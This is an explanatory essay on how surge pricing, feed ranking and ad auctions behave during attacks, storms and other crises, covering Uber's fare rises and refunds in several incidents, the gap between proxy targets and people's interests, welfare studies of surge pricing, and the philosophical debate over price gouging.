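# How pricing, recommendation and advertising systems behave in sudden crises

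## What are these systems, and what does a crisis change for them?

Software now sets the fare for many car rides, orders the posts in social media feeds and chooses the adverts that appear between them. Each of these systems is an optimizer, a deployed system that scores the available options on a measurable target and picks the highest-scoring one. Companies build and tune optimizers on data from ordinary days, and most people hardly notice them until an emergency. Chen, Mislove and Wilson recall in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015) that the ride-hailing company had to apologise and refund passengers after fares rose during Hurricane Sandy and again during the hostage siege in Sydney. People have also complained about feeds during shootings and riots, shop prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, and adverts that reached people in grief. Whether such an outcome is a fault, and of what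 kind, depends on how the systems work.

### Pricing systems

A pricing system sets the price of something that is scarce at a given moment, such as a hotel room tonight or a nearby car. Ride-hailing is a useful example because outsiders have measured it. In 2012 Uber added a surge multiplier, which the app applies to the normal fare when ride requests exceed the available cars. At a multiplier of 2.5, a ride that normally costs 20 dollars costs 50.

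Uber says its pricing system mainly uses the number of riders who want cars and the number of drivers free to take them. The system measures both in small zones, so that a crowd in one part of a city does not raise fares in another, and also uses forecasts of market conditions. From these it has to estimate how people will respond to a price. If D(m) is the number of riders who would still request a car at price multiplier m, and S(m) is the number of drivers who would be available, then D falls as m rises and S should grow. In the simplest version, the system picks the m at which D(m) = S(m). Uber similarly describes its aim as a return to balance, but its public account gives no formula, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the calculation gives to revenue.

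Chen and his co-authors worked out some of the mechanics of Uber's surge pricing from outside the company by running 43 simulated copies of the passenger app across downtown San Francisco and midtown Manhattan for four weeks. They counted the cars on the app's map as supply and treated a car that vanished from the map as a probable pick-up. This measure of demand was rough, because a car also vanished when its driver logged off. Prices changed every five minutes and tracked supply, demand and waiting times over the previous five. Most surges lasted less than five minutes. Higher fares drew in a few more drivers and put off a great many passengers, so supply and demand balanced mostly because people gave up or waited. Uber's *How surge works* explains that in some cities a driver's offer now shows an added sum, or a single upfront fare that includes the surge, instead of a multiplier.

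### Recommenders

A recommender decides which posts, videos or products to show a person, and in what order. Meta describes a typical sequence in *Facebook Feed AI system*, which it updated in June 2026. The system gathers the posts that a user's friends, groups and followed pages have shared. A small, quick model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then predict whether the user will scroll past each post, open it in full, or follow its link to another website and stay there for a while. The inputs include who posted, whether the post is a photo or a video, how many friends liked it, and how the user has treated similar posts over the past hours or days. Finally, the system combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score.

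That score usually rewards engagement, meaning recorded user activity such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) that a recommender has to serve users, content providers, the platform and society together, but that on most platforms the formula is mainly a weighted sum of predicted interactions. X, formerly Twitter, gives the formula in the May 2026 description of its feed:

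score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum runs over fifteen actions. Likes, reposts and shares push a post up, while blocks, mutes and reports push it down.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In documentation for the code that Twitter released in 2023, the researcher Solomon Messing found that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (cited in Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). If only those two actions are counted, a post that 20% of viewers would like and 0.1% would reply to scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.001, or about 0.23. A post that 5% would like and 1% would reply to scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.01, or 0.32, so it ranks higher in the feed even though four times as many people would like the first post.

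Outsiders can rarely see the current weights. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and found 30 ranking weights, all set to zero in the published files, with the working values stored elsewhere. The code therefore shows which kinds of engagement the system predicts, but not which of them raise a post's ranking. X's 2026 description indicates whether the weights are positive or negative without giving their size. The 2025 code does show one rule that matters for breaking news. Before scoring posts, the main ranking pipeline drops all those older than 48 hours.

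A recommender can score a new post almost as soon as it appears. The model that produces the scores learns more slowly, although companies have worked hard to close the gap. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that keeps training after its release. Each training record pairs an item shown with what the user did, and the system trains on these records as they arrive. ByteDance updates the live model's stored values for particular users and items about every minute. It updates the general values, which govern how the model combines all its inputs into a prediction, once a day.

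In a seven-day live trial on an advertising model, this continuous training beat training on stored batches by 14 to 18% on a standard accuracy measure, roughly how reliably a model ranks the items people click above those they ignore. In a simulation on public advertising data, the gain was under half a percentage point. Neither trial was designed to test a sudden emergency. Given the split schedule, though, the system might learn within minutes that a particular video was drawing clicks, but not update what it had learned about people's general behavior until the next day.

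### Advertising auctions

An advertising system chooses which advert a person sees at a given moment. The advertiser first selects an audience, by age, place or interests, or from its own list of customers or website visitors. Instagram then holds an auction among the adverts whose audience includes the person. Each advert gets a "total value" score from three ingredients:

- the advertiser's bid;
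- the estimated chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as installing an app;
- a quality score, which reflects how people respond to the advert (by hiding it, for instance) and marks down features such as sensational language.

The ad with the highest total score wins, so the highest bidder can lose. Suppose the score is just the bid multiplied by the estimated chance of an installation, ignoring quality. An ad with a bid of 2 dollars per installation and a 1% chance is then worth 2 cents per showing, and it loses to an ad with a bid of 1 dollar and a 5% chance, which is worth 5 cents.

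All of this has to finish before the page loads. Meta (2024) describes the tight time limits on Andromeda, the system that retrieves candidate adverts from a vast stock. The ranking model that Meta launched on Instagram in late 2025 takes about a tenth of a second to run (Meta, 2026). As evidence of the model's success, Meta reports 3% more conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users. When it published those figures, Meta was still planning to make the model update almost instantly. The information used to choose an advert can also be old. Someone who visited a shop's website last month may still be in that shop's audience today, whatever has happened to them since.

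### What the systems maximise and what people want

A proxy target is the measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what people actually want. It might be clicks, completed trips or revenue, because a computer can count these but cannot measure whether a passenger got home safely at a fair price, or whether an evening of scrolling left someone better informed.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, distinguish explicit feedback, such as a rating, from implicit feedback, such as a click, which only suggests that the person liked the item. They also describe models in which the recorded response is a product, Y = O × R, where O is 1 if the person was exposed to the item, R is 1 if the item was relevant to them, and each is otherwise 0. A recorded zero may therefore mean that the person had no interest or that the system never showed them the item,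 so click data reflect the system's earlier choices as well as the user's wishes. Even a click on something relevant does not record why the person clicked or whether they regretted it. People open footage of an attack out of fear for a relative, for example, and may later wish they had not.

A misaligned output is one that scores well on the proxy target but goes against the interests of those affected, or against what the operator would endorse on reflection. People can disagree about whether a given output, such as a surge fare, fits that description. In *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) built an economic model from Uber's data and estimated that surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue compared with a uniform price level, though the effects differed substantially between the sides of the market. This average cannot settle whether a particular fare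 near the scene of an attack was acceptable, but it is evidence against treating every high fare as a malfunction.

Users and operators don't always judge an output the same way. A company may defend a fare that its passengers resent, or withdraw an advert that most viewers didn't mind. Calling an output misaligned is therefore a claim about somebody's interests or considered judgement. That claim needs its own evidence, because a high score on the system's target doesn't show whether the output fits those interests or that judgement.

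### What changes in a crisis

A crisis is a sudden event that threatens the safety or basic needs of many people, such as an attack, a mass shooting, a riot, a severe storm or the first months of a pandemic. Bereavement also counts, even when it affects only one household, because bereaved people see the same feeds and adverts, which still run on data from before the death.

Demand for cars can also far exceed supply on holidays and after concerts or football matches, but these are not sudden crises. They are scheduled and recur in past data, and most people can plan ahead or wait. A pricing system that counts riders and drivers may get the same numbers in both cases, such as two hundred requests for fifty cars outside a stadium or outside a building under attack. Uber relies on staff to tell the difference, and they cap surge fares in an area during, for example, "major emergencies that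 impact public safety".

A crisis can also change the data in ways that undo what a system has learned. A distribution shift is a change between the data a system was built on and the data it now receives. A café that bakes according to last year's sales meets one when the office across the road closes. Statisticians describe such changes with two quantities. Let X stand for the inputs, such as place, time and number of requests, and Y for the outcome, such as whether a rider accepts the fare. The probability of seeing a given input together with a given outcome is

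P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

where P(X) is how often the input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely the outcome is once the input has occurred.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Some inputs become more or less common, but each input still leads to the same outcomes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a firm that makes predictions about customers from their social and economic circumstances. Over the years, some kinds of customer become more common. If each kind still behaves as before, only P(X) has changed.

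Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcomes. *Streaming Recommender Systems* (2016) gives the example of a manufacturer launching a new version of a product. Demand for the old version drops, even though the product, its price and the shoppers are the same.

Researchers define "concept drift" inconsistently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves the term for cases where P(X) stays the same. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies it to any change in the joint probability, which would include covariate shift. *Frouros* (2022), a paper on software for detecting drift, requires a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. This last definition suits emergencies best, because a disaster seldom changes only one thing.

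If a storm doubles ride requests in one district but riders respond to fares as they would on any busy night, the change is called covariate shift. What the pricing system learned about riders still holds if its data included nights nearly as busy. Otherwise, it has to extrapolate and may get fares wrong. If the same riders are trying to escape rising water, a doubled fare that would normally persuade half of them to wait may persuade almost nobody. This is concept drift, and more data from ordinary nights will not help.

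### Wrong predictions and wrong targets

An optimizer can produce a harmful output because its prediction is wrong, or because its prediction is right but its target is wrong. As an example of a wrong prediction, suppose a hundred people near the scene of an attack request cars, and fifty cars are available. In past data, doubling the fare halved the requests, so the system sets a multiplier of 2 to bring requests down to fifty. But people are frightened, and ninety of them still want a car. Forty go without, and the system raises the fare again at the next update.

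If the system could predict perfectly how frightened people behave, it would find that only a multiplier of 5 brings requests down to fifty. It would set that fare, and every car would find a passenger. The system would have met its target, but the cars would have gone to people able and willing to pay five times the usual price, and those left without a ride might include the people in most danger. A better forecast would not answer an objection to this result, because the objection is to the target.

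Feeds and adverts can fail in the same two ways. A recommender might wrongly predict little interest in a list of emergency shelters, and bury it, because few people clicked on such lists before the storm. Or it might predict quite accurately that violent footage will hold people's attention, and rank the footage first for that reason. In principle, the records can show which failure occurred. If people clicked, paid or installed at about the rate the system had forecast, the prediction was sound and something else caused the failure.

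Wrong predictions and bad targets need different remedies. Fresh data, such as ByteDance's system takes in minute by minute, can correct a prediction but does not change the target. If the target is bad, fresh data may do harm, because a feed that learns faster that people stop to watch a shooting will also spread the footage faster. A cap on fares or a new set of ranking weights changes what the system may do with its predictions, and would be needed even if every prediction were accurate.

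## What did ride-hailing fares do during attacks and storms?

Each surge multiplier applies to only one part of a city. To find the boundaries, Chen and colleagues requested prices from Uber at neighbouring points across Manhattan and San Francisco for eight days, and grouped the points whose multipliers always matched. The areas had odd shapes, which suggests that Uber's staff drew them by hand.

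Suppose a bomb goes off at 10:01 pm in an area where fares are normal. With an update every five minutes, the surge would then develop roughly like this:

1. People leave the nearby bars and open the app. Requests rise while the number of free cars stays the same or falls.
2. At about 10:05 the system compares supply with demand over the previous few minutes. Chen and his co-authors found that the multiplier rose as the gap between the two narrowed, so fares can go up before the cars run out.
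3. The area's multiplier goes from 1 to, say, 1.6. Someone two streets away, across the boundary, may still get the normal fare.
4. On drivers' maps the area turns orange or red, the colours that Uber uses for places with higher earnings. Some drivers head there, while some riders wait or give up.
5. At about 10:10 the system calculates again. If people are still requesting cars and police cordons keep drivers out, the multiplier rises further.

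No employee has to approve any of these steps, and none of them depends on why people want to leave.

High multipliers also occur on ordinary days. Over two weeks, Chen and his co-authors found fares above normal 57% of the time in the part of San Francisco they studied and 14% of the time in Manhattan. Most of these multipliers were 1.5 or lower, but the highest were 4.1 in San Francisco and 2.8 in Manhattan. A doubled fare after an attack can therefore be within the range seen on ordinary days.

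### How Uber and Lyft set fares in 2026

Uber and its main American rival, Lyft, used to charge a fixed rate per mile and per minute, multiplied by any surge. Around 2016 they began shifting to up-front pricing, in which an algorithm quotes one total before the trip. The algorithm's inputs include traffic, weather and short-term shifts in supply and demand, according to *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, a June 2026 investigation by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports.

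In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers price the same trips, generally within six minutes of one another. On 30 routes that they checked without buying a ride, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. Consumer Reports had first published 49.8%, but removed some quotes after Uber pointed out that three volunteers had made mistakes, such as typing the wrong address. On one route in Kansas City, 55 people got 29 different prices.

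Discounts account for part of the spread in prices. At 5:47 pm one day, 18 volunteers priced the same Uber ride in the Phoenix area and saw starting fares of roughly 55 to 60 dollars. After promotions, the totals ranged from 41.21 to 56.96 dollars. Both companies acknowledge using personal data for promotions but deny using it to set base fares. Consumer Reports does not dispute this, but it questions whether market forces alone explain the differences.

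An older experiment counts against Lyft's suggestion that dozens of people checking one route could have pushed up its price, at least when they don't book. Chen, Mislove and Wilson ran 43 copies of Uber's app in one spot for an hour at a time. In places where they expected no surge, such as residential streets at 4 am, the surge multiplier stayed at 1 throughout. Uber objects that market conditions change almost every second, so two requests are never for quite the same trip. Consumer Reports cannot rule this out because it had no data on driver supply or on small differences in riders' locations.

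None of the volunteers priced a ride during an emergency, but the results suggest that a crisis surge would now be harder to detect. In 2017 a rider could post a screenshot of the surge multiplier, but a single total does not show how much of it is surge, and a neighbour's lower quote may only reflect a promotion. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, ordered Uber, Lyft and seven other companies to explain how they set prices. James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the order begins a study and is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

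### The Sydney siege, December 2014

On 15 December 2014 a gunman held hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people hurried to leave the district. Uber's minimum fare near the siege reached 100 Australian dollars (82 US dollars), more than four times the earlier fare, according to *Uber's Surge Pricing Near Siege in Sydney Sparks Outrage*, a republished NBC News report.

Uber at first defended the fares. Its staff wrote on Twitter that higher prices would encourage more drivers to pick people up, in a message later quoted by the fact-checking website Snopes. *Uber pulls surge pricing in sydney cbd during hostage situation* (2014) recounts that the company reversed course after the news site Mashable published the fares. Uber then offered free rides out of the district and refunds to people who had already paid. CNNMoney reported a refund limit of 200 Australian dollars, though Uber later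 said it had refunded all the higher fares in full.

On 23 December, Uber published *An Apology*, in which Curran (2014) explained that surge pricing had started automatically and wrote, "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision." Leaving the higher fares in place was a decision because, although an algorithm had raised them, people at Uber knew about the siege and publicly defended the surge before they ended it.

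Uber had already said in July 2014 that it would cap prices in the United States during disasters and emergencies. CNNMoney could not establish whether the policy applied elsewhere. Curran wrote that the company was working on a standard global policy.

### The London Bridge attack, June 2017

By 2017 Uber's London staff were used to switching surge off after attacks, and had done so that spring after those in Westminster and Manchester. On the night of Saturday 3 June, three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbed people in the streets around Borough Market, killing eight. Snopes traced the public warnings, and International Business Times UK's *'Lower than low'* gives the times at which Uber said it had acted:

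- **Just after 10:00 pm:** the attack begins.
- **10:28 pm:** the Metropolitan Police post a first warning on Twitter.
- **10:37 pm:** ambulance service staff tell people to avoid the area.
- **10:50 pm:** Uber switches surge off around the scene.
- **11:40 pm:** Uber extends the switch-off to all of central London.

Based on these times, surge pricing near the scene continued for almost 50 minutes after the attack began and for 22 minutes after the first police warning. Police killed the attackers within eight minutes of the first emergency call, according to *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017). The surge therefore outlasted the attack by roughly half an hour, while people were still trying to get away.

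International Business Times (2017) reported that Uber's staff learned of the attack from the BBC. Elvidge (2017), the company's London manager, said in *London Bridge Attack* that they suspended surge pricing around the area as soon as they heard. That may well be true, because most of the delay could have passed before anyone at Uber knew. A spokesperson also told Snopes that Uber turned off surge pricing in the area before the first police statement. Uber did so before the police posted a statement on their website at 3:58 am, but after they tweeted at 10:28 pm.

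The second switch-off mattered because each surge area has its own multiplier. One rider complained of a 2.1 multiplier during the attack. Another reported being charged £40 for a £7 trip from Knightsbridge to Victoria. Both places are several kilometres west of London Bridge, so turning surge off around the bridge would not have lowered that fare.

Riders also disputed when the high fares ended. Some said that surge pricing lasted past midnight, according to ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack*, and HuffPost reported that fares appeared to stay high for as long as two hours after the attack. Uber's own accounts differ slightly. Its spokesperson told Snopes that the wider switch-off came about an hour and a half after the first reports, which would be close to midnight if the police tweet was the first report. Riders outside central London could also have seen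 surge fares after 11:40, which would be consistent with Uber's account. The evidence consists of company statements and riders' posts, which don't establish a more exact time.

### Other attacks, and Hurricane Sandy

Uber's fares nearly doubled after a bomb injured 29 people in New York's Chelsea neighbourhood on 17 September 2016, according to *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing* (Roberts, 2016). *Uber rescinded automated surge pricing* (Brown) reports that Uber announced on Twitter at 9:46 pm that it had turned off surge pricing in the area. Both writers put the explosion at around 9:30 pm, but that time is too uncertain to reliably calculate the delay between the explosion and the announcement.

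Riders were still complaining up to three hours later, but Roberts could not tell whether they were mistaken or were describing earlier trips. *Uber disaster response hurricane price cap*, a later article on Uber's emergency policy, mentions criticism that the company failed to suspend surge pricing after the bombing. Uber's tweet is evidence that it did suspend surge pricing, though only after some riders had faced the higher fares.

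On 15 September 2017, a bomb exploded on an Underground train at Parsons Green in west London, and 29 people went to hospital. Uber turned surge pricing off and promised to refund all journeys from the affected area. It told International Business Times (2017) that its staff usually turn surge pricing off within a few minutes of learning what has happened. Uber's claim is about its usual practice, and those few minutes may not include the time staff take to find out about an incident.

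On 12 April 2022 a gunman attacked passengers on the subway in Sunset Park, Brooklyn. Uber and Lyft fares jumped after the city sent emergency alerts telling people to avoid the area, according to *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022). Latin Times reported that one rider, who needed to reach a doctor in Manhattan, posted a screenshot of an $85.05 Uber fare from about 10:40 am. The surge can't be calculated from the screenshot without the normal fare for that trip. Both companies switched off surge pricing in Sunset Park, and Uber also capped prices across the city. Uber already had a round-the-clock security centre and a policy of capping fares immediately in major emergencies, but fares still rose before staff stepped in.

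International Business Times' *Brooklyn Subway Attack Causes Uber, Lyft Price Hike* reports similar complaints after a failed bombing in New York in December 2017, when fares reached up to four times the usual level, and after a shooting in Seattle in January 2020.

Hurricane Sandy in 2012 is the earliest case and the least documented. Chen and his co-authors record the apology and the refunds, but no fares or times. Unlike an attack, a hurricane is usually forecast days ahead, so staff can set a cap on fares before demand rises.

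### How long people took to intervene

In most of the attacks, requests jumped and fares rose automatically. Staff then found out from the news or from other people, someone switched surge off by hand, and refunds followed. In Sydney, though, staff defended the surge before ending it. The software could raise a fare within about five minutes, but during the London Bridge attack staff took ten times as long to lower it.

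| Event | Reported fare | Delay before local switch-off | Dispute over timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | No figure | Unknown | None reported |
| Sydney siege, 2014 | More than 4 times normal | Unknown; staff first defended the surge | Uber admitted it should have acted at once |
| Chelsea bomb, 2016 | Nearly double | Uncertain; Uber's notice came at 9:46 pm | Complaints continued for up to three hours |
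| London Bridge, 2017 | 2.1 times normal in one complaint | Almost 50 minutes; about 1 hour 40 minutes for central London | Some riders said surge lasted past midnight |
| Parsons Green, 2017 | No figure | Unknown; Uber said "a few minutes" was usual | Riders complained, but gave no rival time |
| Brooklyn shooting, 2022 | $85.05 for one trip; normal fare unknown | Unknown | None reported |

London Bridge is the only case with reasonably firm times for both the attack and when Uber switched off surge pricing. One delay is not enough to tell whether Uber became faster between 2014 and 2022, whatever it promised in its policies.

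### Refunds

Uber's refunds varied in size. After the London attacks, it refunded the whole fare for journeys from the affected area. In Brooklyn, it offered to return "unintended charges", which Jalopnik's *Uber, Lyft Face Criticism Over Surge Prices After NYC Subway Shooting* interpreted as only the surge portion. If a trip normally costs £20 and the multiplier is 2.1, the rider pays £42. The rider would get back all £42 under the London policy and, on that reading, £22 under the Brooklyn offer.

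Refunds don't help someone who sees a £42 fare, cannot afford it and starts walking, because there is no trip to refund. After the London Bridge attack, one Twitter user wrote that surge pricing had left many people unable to get home. A single post cannot establish how many, and a list of completed trips would not include them. A refund announced the next day also comes too late to affect anyone's choice. Free rides offered during the emergency, as in Sydney, can reach people before they give up, although people dispute whether enough cars come without higher fares.

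Refunds alone are weak evidence that managers thought the original fares were wrong, because a company can refund fares for other reasons. Elvidge presented the London refunds as part of Uber's help to people caught up in the attack, while HuffPost reported that the company decided on full refunds after many complaints. Both motives could have played a part.

### The JFK taxi stoppage, January 2017

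In one case, people objected because Uber had turned surge pricing off. On Saturday 28 January 2017, protesters gathered at New York's JFK airport against President Trump's order blocking some Middle Eastern travellers and refugees. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents many immigrant drivers, called on taxi drivers to stop work at the airport from 6 to 7 pm. At 7:36 pm, Uber announced on its New York account that it was turning off surge pricing for airport trips.

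Morris (2017) reported in *Uber Responds to Rage over Alleged 'Strikebreaking' During Immigration Protests* that critics accused Uber of trying to undermine the stoppage or profit from it. Calls to delete the app spread under the hashtag #DeleteUber. A spokesman replied that Uber had turned off surge pricing to avoid profiting from the extra demand during the protest.

Uber's notice came 36 minutes after the stoppage was due to end, which gives the company some support. People were also angry about other things, including chief executive Travis Kalanick's seat on one of Trump's advisory panels. Still, the critics had a point about prices, because taxi drivers had made cars scarce on purpose, and a cheaper substitute weakens that kind of protest whatever the company intends.

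Leaving surge pricing on also carried risks. Officials had restricted the train between the subway and the airport, and some protesters were taking Uber there. Morris notes that high fares could have led people to accuse the company of profiting from the protest or trying to suppress it. Just over four months later, after the London Bridge attack, International Business Times found that people were using #DeleteUber again, this time because surge pricing had been on.

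## Are people better off when fares rise in an emergency?

Uber's staff in Sydney said that higher fares would bring in more drivers. Many economists agree, and also think that higher fares lead people who can wait or walk to leave the scarce cars to others. If both effects are strong, switching off surge pricing after an attack leaves more people without a ride. There is decent evidence for both effects, but nearly all of it comes from nights when nobody was in danger.

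### A concert and a 26-minute outage

*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares two nights in New York. On one of them, 21 March 2015, the singer Ariana Grande played a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden. When it ended, up to four times as many people as usual opened the app nearby. The surge multiplier was above 1 for 35 of the next 75 minutes and peaked at 1.8. Up to twice as many drivers as before were active in the area. Requests grew far less than app openings, because many people saw the fare and closed the app. Those who requested a car were as likely as before to get one, and waited 2.6 minutes on average.

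A technical fault stopped surge pricing across the city from 1:24 to 1:50 am on New Year's Day 2015, and the multiplier dropped from 2.7 to 1. Riders took the available cars, and waits grew longer. Hall and colleagues write that a few people got a good deal but "most were left without a ride at all".

The paper by Hall and colleagues gives no percentage for the fall in completed requests. According to the abstract that Uber published for it, waits were 8 minutes and the share of requests *unfulfilled* rose to 25%. That would mean three-quarters of requests succeeded, which contradicts the paper. The 25% may be the share that succeeded, mislabelled as the share that failed. The only finding common to both texts is that many more requests failed than usual.

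Hall was Uber's head of economic research and Kendrick was one of its data scientists. Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, took no payment from Uber but worked with its data and staff. The three concede that drivers may have gone to the concert because they knew when it would end, regardless of the fare. The outage is better evidence because it happened at random on a night when demand was high anyway. But the same fault stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were working, so the three could only guess that drivers went home.

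Another problem is that the completion rate, the share of requests that end in a trip, leaves out people who see the fare and give up without making a request. Suppose 100 people each want a ride and only 40 cars are available. At the normal fare, all 100 make a request and the completion rate is 40%. If the fare rises until 60 of them give up, the rate is 100%. Forty people get home in both cases, so the rate is a poor measure of how many people the app helps, though it is a fair measure of how smoothly the app runs.

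### Wild goose chases

A fare that is too low can also reduce the number of trips that the same cars make. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) explains how. On a normal evening, the app sends a car from a few streets away. When almost every car is busy, the nearest free one may be across town, and an app that always dispatches a car at once sends it anyway. The driver then spends a long time driving empty, which leaves fewer free cars for the next request and makes the next pick-up take even longer. Hourly earnings fall, some drivers log off, and the shortage gets worse.

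In their model, every working driver is waiting for a request, driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger. Let L be the number of drivers, t the length of an average trip and T the average pick-up time. Let I(T) be the number of waiting drivers needed to keep pick-ups that short. The number of trips the drivers can complete per minute is then

S = (L − I(T)) / (t + T)

Suppose there are 40 cars and each trip takes 15 minutes. If ten cars are waiting and a pick-up takes 3 minutes, the 30 busy drivers complete 30/18 trips a minute, or 100 an hour. If only one car is waiting and a pick-up takes 15 minutes, the 39 busy drivers complete 39/30 trips a minute, or 78 an hour. More drivers are busy, but they carry fewer people. Taxis that pick people up off the street don't have this problem, because their drivers don't travel empty to a booked passenger.

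Castillo and colleagues, one of whom worked at Uber, found the pattern in data on Uber trips in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. Once spare capacity fell below a threshold they had calculated from the model, pick-up times, cancellations and the share of unserved customers rose steeply. They also calculated that if Uber had to charge one price all week, it could avoid the chases at busy times only by setting that price higher than 92% of the prices it would charge with surge pricing.

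This is a good argument for raising fares far enough to prevent the chases, but a much weaker one for raising them further, because welfare in the model changes only gradually with price above that threshold. An app can also ration rides or refuse to send cars from far away. Both make the service less reliable or create queues, and *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the version published in 2025, concludes that surge pricing performs better than changes to the matching. But that conclusion is about everyday operation, and a queue might be acceptable for an hour after a bombing.

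### Castillo's estimate for Houston

Castillo's 2025 paper gives the most complete accounting of who gains and who loses. The data cover about half a million Uber trips that began in central Houston between 16 March and 8 April 2017, when Lyft did not operate there. They also include people who opened the app without requesting a ride.

At the time, Uber's algorithm rounded its multipliers, so two riders in almost identical conditions could see different fares. Castillo used these accidental differences to measure how riders and drivers respond to price, and drew on experiments for their longer-run responses. Castillo then simulated the same market with surge pricing and with a uniform price level.

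Surge pricing produces an overall gain of 2.15% of gross revenue. For every $100 they spend, riders gain the equivalent of $3.57, while drivers lose 98 cents and Uber loses 50 cents in current profit. (These figures add up to $2.09, not $2.15; Castillo's 2020 draft attributed a similar gap to sales tax.) Riders at all income levels gain. Drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women. A study of two Chinese cities, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers*, similarly found that part-time drivers gained the most from surge pricing and full-timers the least.

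The draft had a smaller total gain (1.59%) and a larger gain for riders (5.25%). The sizes of the effects therefore depend on modelling choices, but the same groups gain and lose in both versions.

Riders gain from surge pricing because cars arrive sooner and scarce cars go to the people willing to pay most for them. Average fares are also lower, because a uniform fare would have to be high enough all week to keep drivers from being sent to distant pickups on Saturday night.

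Little of this applies to an attack. Castillo compared two pricing policies, each applied every night of the year. A company that surges all year but caps its fares for a few hours after a bombing would keep nearly all the benefit of surging, because nearly all its trips happen at other times. The data also come from ordinary weeks in spring. Even in those weeks, Castillo found that riders respond little to the fare once they have opened the app, since many have a flight to catch or an appointment to keep. Frightened people would presumably respond even less.

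### One hundred people and forty cars

A lot depends on whether more drivers can reach the scene. Suppose 100 people are trying to leave an area that has 40 cars, and the normal fare is 20 dollars. Each increase of 1 in the multiplier m puts off 20 riders and attracts 20 more drivers, so that

riders = 120 − 20m

cars = 20 + 20m

At the normal fare (m = 1), 60 people go without a ride. Supply and demand are equal at m = 2.5, when 70 people ride at 50 dollars each. Thirty of them would have had no car at the normal fare, and anyone who wants to ban surge pricing in emergencies has to account for their loss.

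Now suppose the police close the roads, so no more cars can get in. The fare has to rise to 80 dollars (m = 4) before only 40 people still want a ride. Forty people would also have ridden at the normal fare. The higher fare determines which 40 people get a ride, but the extra 2,400 dollars they pay in total buys no additional trips.

The high fare may still do better than chance at getting cars to the people who need them most. Suppose ten of the hundred people cannot walk. If all hundred request a car at once and the order is random, about four of the ten will get one. At 80 dollars, all ten will get one if they can all afford it, but only two will if the other eight cannot. The high fare is therefore better than chance for these ten people if more than four of them can pay it. The app cannot check this, because it records who accepted the fare but not who needed the ride.

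Real emergencies fall somewhere between these two cases. Drivers may be able to reach the edge of a cordon, but some will stay away from gunfire however high the fare. Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that higher fares drew in only a few extra drivers even on ordinary days, although the response in the concert figures appears much stronger. Offering people more money to drive towards an attack is also an obvious worry.

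A company could separate the two effects of the fare by paying drivers 2.5 times the normal rate and charging riders the normal price. If the roads were open, 70 cars would come, as before, and which 70 of the 100 people got them would be a matter of luck. This would cost the company 30 dollars a trip, or 2,100 dollars in all.

### The moral dispute

Many people object to higher prices in an emergency whatever the effect on supply. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler report a telephone survey in which 82% of respondents called it unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars the morning after a snowstorm. They explain such answers by a rule they call dual entitlement: customers are entitled to the usual terms, and firms to their usual profit. Under this rule, a shop may pass on a higher cost but may not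 charge more just because customers are desperate. In a paper excerpted in The Faculty Lounge's *Elias, Lacetera, and Macis on Price Surges and Economic Trade-offs* (2025), Elías, Lacetera and Macis list surge pricing in extreme weather among the price rises that have caused moral outrage.

By this rule, a surge fare is defensible to the extent that it compensates drivers for real danger or long detours, but not where it only reflects how badly people want to leave.

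A survey can show what people consider fair, but not whether they are right. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski thinks they are mostly wrong about price gouging, which means charging far above the normal price for essentials in an emergency. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008), he compares someone who sells generators at a high price after a hurricane with someone who stays home and sells nothing. Hardly anyone blames the person who stays home, yet the seller does more for the victims, who buy because the deal leaves them better off. Zwolinski argues that if it is permissible not to trade at all, a trade that benefits both sides can hardly be seriously wrong. High prices also attract supplies and discourage hoarding, so a ban on price gouging may hurt the people it is meant to protect.

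Jeremy Snyder, another philosopher, replied in *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009) that this leaves out how essential goods get distributed. Snyder argued that sellers owe their customers equal respect, and that very high prices put things everyone needs out of reach of the poor. Snyder accepts increases that cover a seller's added costs and risks, but thinks that beyond that, sellers should look for fairer ways to share out their stock, such as a limit per customer. Zwolinski answered in the same year that critics have to compare high prices with realistic alternatives, which may be no fairer to the poor.

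Zwolinski and Snyder disagree less about some emergencies than about others. If high fares bring thirty more people home, Zwolinski's case is strong, and customers would have to accept fewer rides to get the fairer access Snyder wants. Behind a police cordon, the cars are already there, so higher fares don't add any. Zwolinski can still say that an 80-dollar ride is better than none, but he can't argue that high fares increase supply, and Snyder's objection to how the rides are distributed remains.

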